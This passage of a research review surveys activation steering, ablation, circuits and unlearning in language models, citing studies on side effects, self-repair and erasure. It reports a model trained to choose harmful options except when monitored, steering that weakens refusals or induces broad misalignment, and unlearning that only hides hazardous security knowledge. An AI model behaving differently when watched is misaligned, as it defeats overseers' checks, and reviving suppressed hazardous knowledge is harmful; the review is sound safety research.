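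Steering worked, and without a passage the models still answered from memory about as well as before. But an irrelevant passage misled them far more often. Three of the four models lost more than 80% of the answers they had previously gotten right when given such a passage. The other four methods did no better overall, and the drop across all five was between 10 and 25 percentage points.

The edits mostly preserved general abilities. MMLU and GSM8K scores usually rose or fell by a few points, though one kind of trained vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 27 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. Most of these edits would have seemed acceptable if judged only by the first two kinds of test.

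The training examples may explain why an edit can pass those tests and fail the third. They contained either a relevant passage or none, so a vector that makes the model use any passage it is given would work on all of them. Suppose the vector adds 3 to the logit of whatever answer the passage suggests. Without a passage, it raises no logit and the model still answers from memory. With the sentence about Kentucky, it adds 3 to the logit of "Kentucky".

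Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem when they plotted activations from their other task. Inputs from the changed condition lay close to inputs that called for the opposite treatment, so a vector built to separate the original groups was unlikely to tell the two apart. One could add irrelevant passages to the training examples, but they doubt that such tuning would protect against unanticipated changes.

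They compared the edited models only with the unmodified ones. Instructing a model to trust the passage might also make it more gullible, and their experiment doesn't show whether the edits or the instruction would do more harm.

### Which combinations do worst

A broader benchmark, first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, measures how steering for one behavior changes many others. In the published version, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 18 datasets in nine groups. They call the unintended change *entanglement* and define it as

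entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²]

where y and y′ are the scores on a dataset before and after steering, and the sum covers the n datasets outside the target group. Suppose four of these scores change by +1, −1, +2 and −20 points. Their average change is only −4.5 points, but the entanglement is 10.1. Gains and losses can't cancel, and one large change counts for more than several small ones. An accidental improvement counts as entanglement too.

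Siu and colleagues measure effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves. If steering raises a score from 60% to 70%, it closes a quarter of the gap to 100%, so its effectiveness is 25%. The table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement for edits meant to reduce hallucination and social bias. A negative number means the edit made the target behavior worse.

| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
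|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, direction removed | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| The same, reset to an average instead of zero | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| Principal component, added at one layer | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |
| Principal component, added at several layers | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |

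The worst results came from trying to reduce hallucination in Gemma, where four of the five methods increased it. In Llama and Qwen, most hallucination edits changed other behaviors more than they reduced hallucination. Bias edits made only small improvements, none with an effectiveness above 20%, but their side effects were even smaller, so their ratios of improvement to side effects were much higher.

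No method was best in every case. Adding a principal component at several layers gave the best ratio for bias in Gemma and Qwen but the worst in Llama. Two methods with the same target could have opposite side effects. In Llama, contrastive activation addition and the single-layer principal component both reduced unsupported claims, but the model contradicted its source text more often with contrastive activation addition and less often with the principal component.

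Across everything that Siu and colleagues steered, social behaviors changed most, including sycophancy, favoring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. The worst decline was 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted political opinions, by up to 28% to the left in Gemma and 25% to the right in Llama, so predicting this side effect from one model would have given the wrong direction for the other.

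Reasoning scores had an entanglement below 2%, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the main reasoning tests were multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single token. Bao and colleagues found far larger losses when steered models had to write out solutions to school mathematics problems.

Siu and colleagues also discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering against hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only prompts whose activations resembled a set of reference examples gave a better balance. This method failed for bias because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary instructions, so it steered when it shouldn't have.

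Siu and colleagues suggest that entanglement may arise because models pack many concepts into overlapping directions. They call this a hypothesis because their experiments don't isolate the overlapping parts.

Group averages can also hide cases where an edit improves a score without having its intended effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared the effects of steering meant to reduce stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. It found that steering suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in fine-tuned models, which the aggregate scores did not reveal.

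### A narrow vector with broad effects

An edit can change behaviors that aren't closely related to its target. Steering for harmless concepts can weaken a model's refusals, a risk that Li, Fastowski and colleagues examine in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. A vector for a narrow fault can have even wider effects.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector for such a narrow fault could do the same. They tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of requests unrelated to the fault, and counted answers that were both harmful and coherent.

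| Version of the model | First test, average (range) | Second test, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1% (0 to 3%) | 2% (0 to 4%) |
| Fine-tuned on the narrow fault | 12% (1 to 22%) | 21% (7 to 33%) |
| Steered with a vector for the narrow fault | 25% (11 to 58%) | 36% (15 to 62%) |

Steering did more damage than the fine-tuning in all six models and on both tests. The steered models' harmful answers also contained fewer stray references to code, so they showed less sign of where the problem came from. At very high steering strengths, the models gave fewer harmful answers, but only because their text no longer made sense.

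Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not produce a comparable increase, and Cao and colleagues think that differences in how researchers make vectors may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Both tests consist of requests for harmful content, so the figures don't measure how often a steered model would misbehave on ordinary questions. They do show that testing a vector only on its own subject can miss a serious effect.

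### Side effects of prompts and training

Defenders of steering can reply that the alternatives have side effects too. The appendix to Anthropic's 2024 study gives direct evidence that prompts do. Durmus and colleagues told Claude to hold one of five positions on abortion rights, from strong support to strong opposition, and then asked it about both abortion and immigration.

Depending on the position, the share of anti-abortion answers varied from 13% to 83%, a range of 70 points. The share of anti-immigration answers varied from 16% to 51%, a range of 35 points, although the prompts never mentioned immigration. The feature for opposition to abortion had moved the two shares by 50% and 21.6%. The side effect was about half as large as the main effect for the prompts and about 43% as large for the feature. Five prompts and one feature are too few to rank the two methods, but the prompts were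 clearly no more specific than the feature.

In both cases, the model may have been predicting what else a person with those views would believe. If opinions on the two subjects go together in its training text, any method that changes the model's opinions on one may also change its opinions on the other.

Training can also change behaviors it doesn't target. Siu and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models less fair or worse at avoiding toxic text, and others in which training on human feedback made models more sycophantic. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models also showed side effects, though steering did worse in that comparison.

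The most complete head-to-head test so far favors prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the same kind of task as AxBench. It combined eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, knowledge, reasoning and bias, into one score with equal weights. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also having larger side effects.

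The table shows some of their results for the 2B model. Concept and relevance scores run from 0 to 2, as in AxBench. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept score, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Same short instruction for every concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
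| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Imitation of a prompt, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Trained vector (Wu and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Some loss of relevance is unavoidable in this task, since an answer about tax returns that has to mention apple trees will wander. But the amount lost varies widely by method. The prompt written for each concept and Wu and colleagues' trained vector express the concept about equally well, but the vector loses more than four times as much relevance. The difference in means loses more than twice as much relevance as the prompt and has only a third of its effect.

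The results don't favor every alternative to steering. Full fine-tuning lost more relevance in English than any activation edit in the table and had a weaker effect than the imitation of a prompt, though Yang and colleagues could test it on only a few concepts. The short instruction did much worse than the prompt written for each concept. It lost as much relevance as LoRA but had a weaker effect, so prompting's advantage depends a good deal on how well the prompt is worded.

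The last column tests specificity under changed conditions, and most methods did worse on it. Of the 13 methods that had a clear effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency. The concept was usually about as strong as in English, so checking only the intended effect would have missed the damage.

Side effects generally grew with steering strength, but some weak edits slightly improved scores they were not meant to affect. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vector's direction, these gains disappeared or became losses. They therefore attribute the gains to overlap between concepts rather than to a general benefit of small disturbances.

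## Does removing a component remove the concept?

Ablating a component that clearly writes a concept into the residual stream may barely change the model's answers, because later components make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

### The Hydra effect

Researchers can detect self-repair by comparing two measures of a component's importance. The *direct effect* is what the component itself adds to a token's logit, with the final normalization held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they ablate the component and let the later layers recompute their outputs.

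In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the direct effect of every layer in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model and the damage caused by ablating it. Their prompts required the model to recall a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct effect suggests, because it also removes the layer's input to later layers. For most layers and prompts, ablation did less damage than that, and the two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers.

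"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" describes an example in which ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the model's answer. The effect's name refers to the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late MLP layers also compensated. They normally subtract from the leading answer's logit, and they subtracted less when the attention layer had added less.

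DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form. Dropout therefore can't explain the backups in this model.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.5. Here is one way the numbers could work out:

| Contribution to the right answer's logit | Before ablation | After ablation |
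|---|---|---|
| The ablated head | 2.0 | 0 |
| A later head | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| A later neuron that works against the answer | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Extra from normalization | – | 0.2 |
| Total | 12.0 | 11.5 |

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Here, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, so the rest of the model offsets three quarters of the loss. The later head contributes 0.9 of the 1.5, the neuron 0.4, and normalization 0.2.

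Normalization contributes to self-repair. The outputs of different components often point in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the residual stream vector. The model then divides that vector by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. In the example, this multiplies 11.3 by about 1.018. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair.

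The size of this contribution depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, the divisor was measured on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. It shrank on 91% of these tokens when the replacement was the head's output from unrelated text, on 99% when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zero. For another head, in the last layer, zeroing the output sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been helping. No later component could have caused this, so it must have come from normalization.

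### Partial and uneven repair

McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers and tested only factual prompts, whereas Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still had a small but noticeable effect on average.

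Individual results varied a lot around these averages. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head, later components could restore almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so that the model did better without the head. Some heads had a sizeable direct effect that was unrelated to the effect of ablating them. Only a few neurons stopped suppressing the answer on any one prompt, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

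Nobody knows why self-repair happens. Rushing and Nanda favor the speculative explanation that each layer slightly improves the current prediction. If an earlier layer contributes less, later layers have more left to improve, so repair would happen without any dedicated backup component.

These are old models, but Peng and colleagues also found overlapping information in their 2026 experiments with parallel residual streams, and this overlap hid part of the damage from removing a single stream. A component's direct effect therefore poorly predicts the effect of removing it, and a small change after ablation may mean only that another part of the model took over its role.

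### Circuits shared between tasks

Removing a whole group of components should leave fewer backups. Interpretability researchers call a small group of components responsible for a behavior a circuit, and they usually check a circuit by removing it and seeing whether the behavior suffers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also ask whether the same components matter from one example to the next and whether removing them harms only the intended task.

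The experiments used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, matching colors to objects in a passage, two sets of school science questions, and choosing the right name to finish a sentence. In the last task, for example, the model should complete "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with "Frodo".

Li and Subramani took 1,000 examples per task and made a second version of each with a different right answer, for instance by swapping the names. They estimated how much each component mattered by multiplying the difference between its activations in the two versions by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the right answer's log-probability is to that activation. They calculated the gradient in two ways, integrated gradients and relevance patching. The top 10% of components for each example formed that example's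 circuit, and components in at least half of the example circuits formed the task's circuit.

They did all this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual neurons. Three numbers summarize the results:

- *Reuse* is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- *Necessity* compares removing the circuit with removing random components. If a model scores 100% normally, 90% without a random set, and 40% without the circuit, necessity is (90 − 40)/100 = 0.5.
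- The *specificity gap* is how many more points of accuracy a task loses without its own circuit than without another task's circuit, on average.

| Units and method | Median reuse | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
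| Heads and blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The circuits of heads and blocks vary little from example to example, but removing another task's circuit hurts a task about as much as removing its own. Removing a task's neurons, by contrast, hurts that task far more than the others, but they make up less than a twentieth of those the model uses on a typical example.

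The choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference in Li and Subramani's experiments. For heads and blocks, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. This is reassuring because Li and Janson found that zero ablation exaggerates a component's importance, but Li and Subramani did not try ablation with the optimal constant.

The method used to find the circuit matters much more. Removing the heads and blocks chosen by relevance patching did only slightly more damage than removing random ones. Relevance patching and integrated gradients often chose different components for the same task, with an overlap of only 0.23 (the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across both circuits). The circuits that integrated gradients found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

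The MLP blocks explain much of this. For every task, integrated gradients put an average of between 20 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 MLP blocks in each example's circuit. Removing nearly every MLP block would ruin almost anything a model does. Too few blocks also remain outside the circuit to form a random set with the same mix of components, so the necessity figures for that model need some caution. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token.

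When Li and Subramani removed only the heads and blocks that were in one task's circuit but not in another's, the other tasks generally lost as much accuracy as the target task. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

They repeated the experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and got results similar to those for neurons. When they removed each task's own features, addition lost all of its accuracy and three other tasks lost 55% to 72% of theirs. When they removed another task's features instead, these four tasks still lost 26% to 31%. So removing neurons or features is more specific to the target task than removing heads or blocks, but it still harms other tasks.

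In the name task, where feature reuse was low, Li and Subramani removed the 256 features shared by at least half the sentences, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed each sentence's own top features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from sentence to sentence. Deleting a single list of features for this skill would therefore remove the template features rather than the ones that pick out the name.

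All the tasks had short answers, and no model had more than 4 billion parameters. Larger models might have enough capacity for circuits that are both stable and separate.

### Facts with several paths

Removing a single fact from a model isn't always easier than removing a skill. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that a model usually keeps answering a factual question correctly until researchers change many of its neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls the fact through several interpretable paths.

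Suppose the right answer has a logit 5 higher than the next-best answer, and no neuron contributes more than 0.25 to that lead. Changing the answer then requires removing at least 20 neurons, or at least 40 if later components restore half of the lost lead. Removing any one of them would have almost no effect, even if its role is easy to interpret.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if they move it to another layer. That may help explain how one layer can stand in for another, because components in different layers can write the same thing to the residual stream.

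This is compatible with the result from Deng and colleagues, who made Gemma 2 2B stop naming Beijing as the capital of China. They zeroed a linked group of features across several layers, which may have blocked several paths at once. They also removed everything the group encoded about China, not just the fact about its capital.

Li and Subramani summarize the evidence as showing that finding which parts of a model cause a factual answer does not straightforwardly show an editor which parts to modify. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, addresses this question.

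Finding where a model stores a fact is a different task from editing that fact. Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the logit of "baseball" when the prompt is about Honus Wagner. An editor could change a later layer, which had played no part in the answer, so that it adds 5 to the logit of "tennis". The edit would work even though the fact isn't stored in that layer. Removing the early layer's contribution instead might not change the answer, because a later layer might still supply "baseball".

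Locating knowledge in a model is still useful for removing it, despite Hase and colleagues' result. Someone who wants to replace an answer needs only one place where an edit can outweigh the old answer. Removing the knowledge requires finding and dealing with every place that can still produce it.

### Suppression and erasure

An edit erases a concept if it removes the knowledge from the model, and suppresses it if the knowledge remains but the model stops expressing it. The two can look the same in ordinary use. A model that no longer mentions Gryffindor may have lost the fact that Harry Potter belongs to that house, or it may only have become less likely to say so.

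*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three existing types of methods for removing information: further training aimed at forgetting, usually called unlearning; edits to the weights that hold particular facts; and edits to the activations.

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, set four requirements for erasure. The edited model should do no better than chance on questions about the concept, keep its other abilities, write fluently when someone asks about the concept, and withstand attempts to bring the knowledge back. Their training method, ELM, uses the model's own sense of what an expert would write. They put one of two descriptions in front of a text on the subject, either that its writer is an expert or that its writer is a novice. The edited model should then give the next token x the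 probability

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

where P(x) is the original probability and η sets the strength. Tokens that an expert is more likely to write than a novice become less likely.

For example, let a model complete "Harry's house is" with only two possible words:

| Next word | Original | Expert | Novice | New, η = 1 | New, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryffindor | 80% | 90% | 30% | 16% | 1% |
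| large | 20% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 99% |

ELM trains small matrices, added mostly to early layers, so that the model's output matches these new probabilities on documents about the concept. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's original probabilities on other text. Gandikota and colleagues added a third term for fluency after finding that smaller models could become incoherent without it.

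The incoherence probably arises because the erasing term only covers existing documents. At each step, the model is given the document's real text and learns what to predict next. When it answers a question, it has to continue from its own words, which soon differ from anything in those documents. The fluency term addresses this by also training the model on continuations that Gandikota and colleagues generate from the new probabilities, one token at a time.

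Each term was tested by leaving it out. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B after it was trained to forget a field of hazardous biology. A separate model measured the perplexity of Zephyr's answers on that subject.

| Version | Erased subject, correct | General knowledge (MMLU), correct | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| All three terms | 29.7% | 56.6% | 11.0 |
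| Without the erasing term | 64.8% | 58.0% | 2.7 |
| Without the term for other text | 24.3% | 23.6% | 22.0 |
| Without the fluency term | 27.6% | 55.7% | 29.8 |

Both tests have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Without the term for other text, the model lost nearly all its knowledge. Without the fluency term, it lost knowledge of the right subject but wrote gibberish when asked about it. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3-70B, wrote almost equally well with or without the fluency term. Gandikota and colleagues think this is because larger models distinguish expert text from novice text more precisely. Even with all three terms, the answers were sometimes fluent but made little sense.

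ELM did less well at erasing a harmless subject, Harry Potter. Llama-2-7B Chat answered 66.4% of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly before the edit and 38.3% after it, so it kept about a third of its advantage over guessing. An earlier method designed specifically for Harry Potter left the score at 58.6%, though the edited model's text was fluent and gave little sign of how much knowledge remained.

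Gandikota and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to identify correct answers about the erased subjects from the edited Zephyr's activations. The classifiers did little better than chance at every layer. This suggests that the knowledge was gone, but text about the erased subjects also produced abnormal activations in the early layers. If the edit scrambles the activations for such text, a classifier will find nothing in them even if later layers still hold the knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues warn that a model could retain knowledge that their measurements miss.

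### Knowledge behind a low score

Shone and Dunlap's other November 2026 post, on uses of neurons, gives the best recent evidence that this happens. They examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about computer security. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where unlearning generalized, they compare the mechanism to a backdoor, in which certain inputs trigger a change in the model's behavior.

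A news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes tests of 23 models after unlearning. Some scored close to 25% on the usual test of 1,987 four-choice questions, about what guessing would produce. Shone and Dunlap then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

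In the Harry Potter example, this would be a model that picks A, B, C or D at random but still assigns "Gryffindor" a higher probability than the names of the other three houses. It has lost the ability to give the answer as a multiple-choice letter.

The neuron results supported the same conclusion. In several of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. So few neurons could hardly have stored all that knowledge, so it is more likely that they had been blocking it.

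The nine models that passed the probability test may not have lost the knowledge either, since it could show up in another test. 新智元 also describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other such facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the models must still have had most of that knowledge.

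Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) point out in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that existing methods overlook the embedding layer, where the model first looks up a vector for each token. They think some of the knowledge the model is meant to forget survives there, and suggest this is one reason why forgetting is so often superficial. Deng and colleagues' results fit this idea, because most of their country features were already active in the first layer.

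### Groups, effects and built-in switches

People who favor editing components can accept most of this and argue that the problem is how researchers choose the components. If a concept has several paths, the edit should cover all of them. In the example at the beginning of this section, ablating both the original head and the later one would lower the logit by about 1.9 instead of 0.5, before any effect of normalization and assuming no other component compensated.

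Finding the whole group is hard because a backup head may look unimportant until the original head is removed. The later head contributed only 0.3 while the original head was working, so a search of the intact model could easily miss it. A thorough search therefore has to ablate, measure again and repeat. It also has to cover many prompts, because the backups vary from prompt to prompt.

Removing larger groups also causes more side effects. In work listed by MATS, a research training program, researchers found that editing several sparse autoencoder features at once could make a model forget various topics. The side effects were at least as large as those of an existing unlearning method, and the researchers concluded that either the autoencoders or the edits would have to improve.

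A better choice of components might keep the number removed small. Anthropic's interpretability team argued in May 2026 that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether editing it will change the output. Arad and colleagues likewise chose features for steering by their effect on the output.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also select neurons by their effect, using gradients to trace which ones lead to an output. They report that circuits of neurons are as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features, so an editor may not need an autoencoder. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits and feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B were about equally necessary and specific, but the feature circuits had only a tenth as many parts. At least some of that difference arises because they took the top 10% of all neurons, but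 only the top 10% of those features whose activity differed between the two versions of a prompt.

Because few neurons are reused across inputs, it may be better to choose them separately for each input, as Li and Subramani did when they removed each sentence's own features. This would work as a run-time edit, but it loses one advantage of component ablation, which is that someone can delete a fixed set of parts just once.

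A more radical approach is to decide where knowledge will be stored before the model learns it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a July 2026 study of pretraining that confines certain knowledge to separate modules, which developers can switch on or off. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, on work by AE Studio with Anthropic, says the aim is to limit access to such knowledge as precisely as possible while letting trusted users keep it. Developers don't have to search for the module because they built it, but they must choose its subject in advance, and the method can't help with a model that already exists.

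## Do edits transfer across tasks, languages and models?

Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning can work when a model has to pick the letter of an answer but not when it compares the full text of the answers. Any edit can fail this way, because researchers build it on one kind of input and people then use it on others.

Tan and colleagues found that most steering vectors still work when the prompt changes within one task, but with a weaker effect. Harder tests include using a vector built from multiple-choice questions in free text, a different task or another language, and applying a method developed on one model to others.

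### From multiple choice to free text

Researchers test steering mostly with multiple-choice questions, and Braun notes that its effect on free text remains understudied. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared the two formats directly, using difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviors in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj used multiple-choice questions to choose the steering layer and strength, limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on three general benchmarks. These settings worked almost equally well on new multiple-choice questions, raising the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used to choose them.

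Raj then gave the models 24 open-ended prompts per behavior, with the same settings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 4, and was not told which answers came from steered models.

| Behavior | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering for sycophancy carried over to free text in both directions. The hallucination vectors made free-text answers slightly less factual whichever way Raj applied them, so they acted more like a general disturbance than a control. But on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark not used to make them, the same vectors had the intended effect in seven of eight combinations of model and direction. So for hallucination, changing the benchmark mattered less than changing the format.

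One likely reason is that a multiple-choice prompt already contains both answers, so the vector only has to make one more likely than the other. In free text, the model has to generate the false claim or the correction itself. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, and a difference of 0.2 on this scale is small.

### From one task to another

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 vectors for writing styles. They built each vector from answers to short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?" and then applied it while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails. Many styles were much weaker in these tasks than in the short answers. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models, but tweet style became stronger.

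These differences may partly come from how the outputs were measured. One model scored the short answers from 0 to 100, and a different model scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. More styles got worse in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues attribute this to summaries being impersonal, but each task also had its own list of styles.

Other vectors work as well on a new task as on the one they were made from. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) made vectors for individual languages in Qwen2.5 7B, using either school mathematics problems or XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On the mathematics problems, the model scored 73.6 without steering, 76.5 with the mathematics vectors and 77.0 with the XNLI vectors. On XNLI, both sets of vectors scored about 75.9.

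A steering vector trained to improve reasoning in mathematics also helped with programming. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) trained the vector as part of a reinforcement learning method and tested it on programming problems in four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

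In these successful cases, both tasks need something that is easy to name, such as working in Hindi or reasoning carefully. But the model may use different directions for two tasks even when we describe what they need in the same words.

### What a model says and what it does

Risk-taking is a good example because the term covers both a person's answers to a questionnaire and their choices in a game. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models two questionnaires and two games. One questionnaire measures the Big Five personality traits, and the other measures willingness to take various risks. In the games, the model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, and each further step can earn more but risks a loss. The researchers added the same vector at the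 same strength in both settings, and tested them separately so that the model's answers could not influence its play.

They compared nine ways of making the vector, which drew on four sources:

- Instructions for a game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible" (two methods).
- The model's own choices, comparing situations in which it took more and less risk (two methods).
- Descriptions of a risk-taking person, for example someone who buys speculative stocks (three methods).
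- Big Five profiles typical of risk-takers, with no mention of risk (two methods).

Each vector's effect is the difference between the results of adding and subtracting it, divided by the standard deviation of that difference for random directions. An effect counts as clear if it is more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. The table gives medians.

| Source of the vector | Effect on play | Effect on questionnaires |
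|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors built from personality descriptions changed what the models said about themselves, but did not clearly change how the models played in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed how they played, but not what they said about themselves. Raising the steering strength did not make either kind of vector change both.

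Game instructions seemed to be an exception, since they affected both. But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible also mentions a large quantity, so its vector might simply make the model choose bigger numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve such shortcut directions from the vectors. After that, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on play, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%.

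Even the own-choice vectors did not capture a general tendency to take risks. They kept only 7% of their effect in the game they were not made from. This could happen if, for example, a vector contained 1 unit of general risk-taking and 13 units of something that affects only the card game. Its effect would be 14 units in the card game and 1 in the balloon game, or about 7% as large.

The researchers could also move a model's reported risk-taking and its actual play in opposite directions. They did this by adding a vector that affects play to the negative of one that affects questionnaire answers. In 77% of cases, the model then reported more risk-taking but played more cautiously, or the reverse. This figure ranged from 69% to 89% across the four models. When both vectors pushed in the same direction, reported risk-taking and play moved together in 91% of cases.

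Many steering tests, including most of Tan and colleagues' datasets, measure whether the model would agree with a statement, so they resemble the questionnaires more than the games. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that the vector will change what the model does. However, the study of questionnaires and games covers only one trait and only single decisions, which the researchers measured from the probabilities of the possible answers. For other traits, questionnaire answers and behavior could be more closely linked.

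### Vectors from a single example

A vector trained on a single example sometimes transfers surprisingly well, even though vectors made from many examples can fail to. The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors fitted by gradient descent to make a chosen text more or less likely after one prompt.

One experiment used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful options in fictional scenarios, except those in which someone was monitoring it. The best vector came from a single prompt on which the model behaved well. Subtracting this vector switched 83% of the model's harmful choices to harmless ones and changed only 1% of its harmless choices. An earlier attempt with contrastive activation addition produced a vector that made the model choose the harmful option whether it was added or subtracted.

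The results depended heavily on the training example, even with identical settings. The post suggests trying each vector on a few other prompts before relying on it, which removes some of the advantage of needing only one example.

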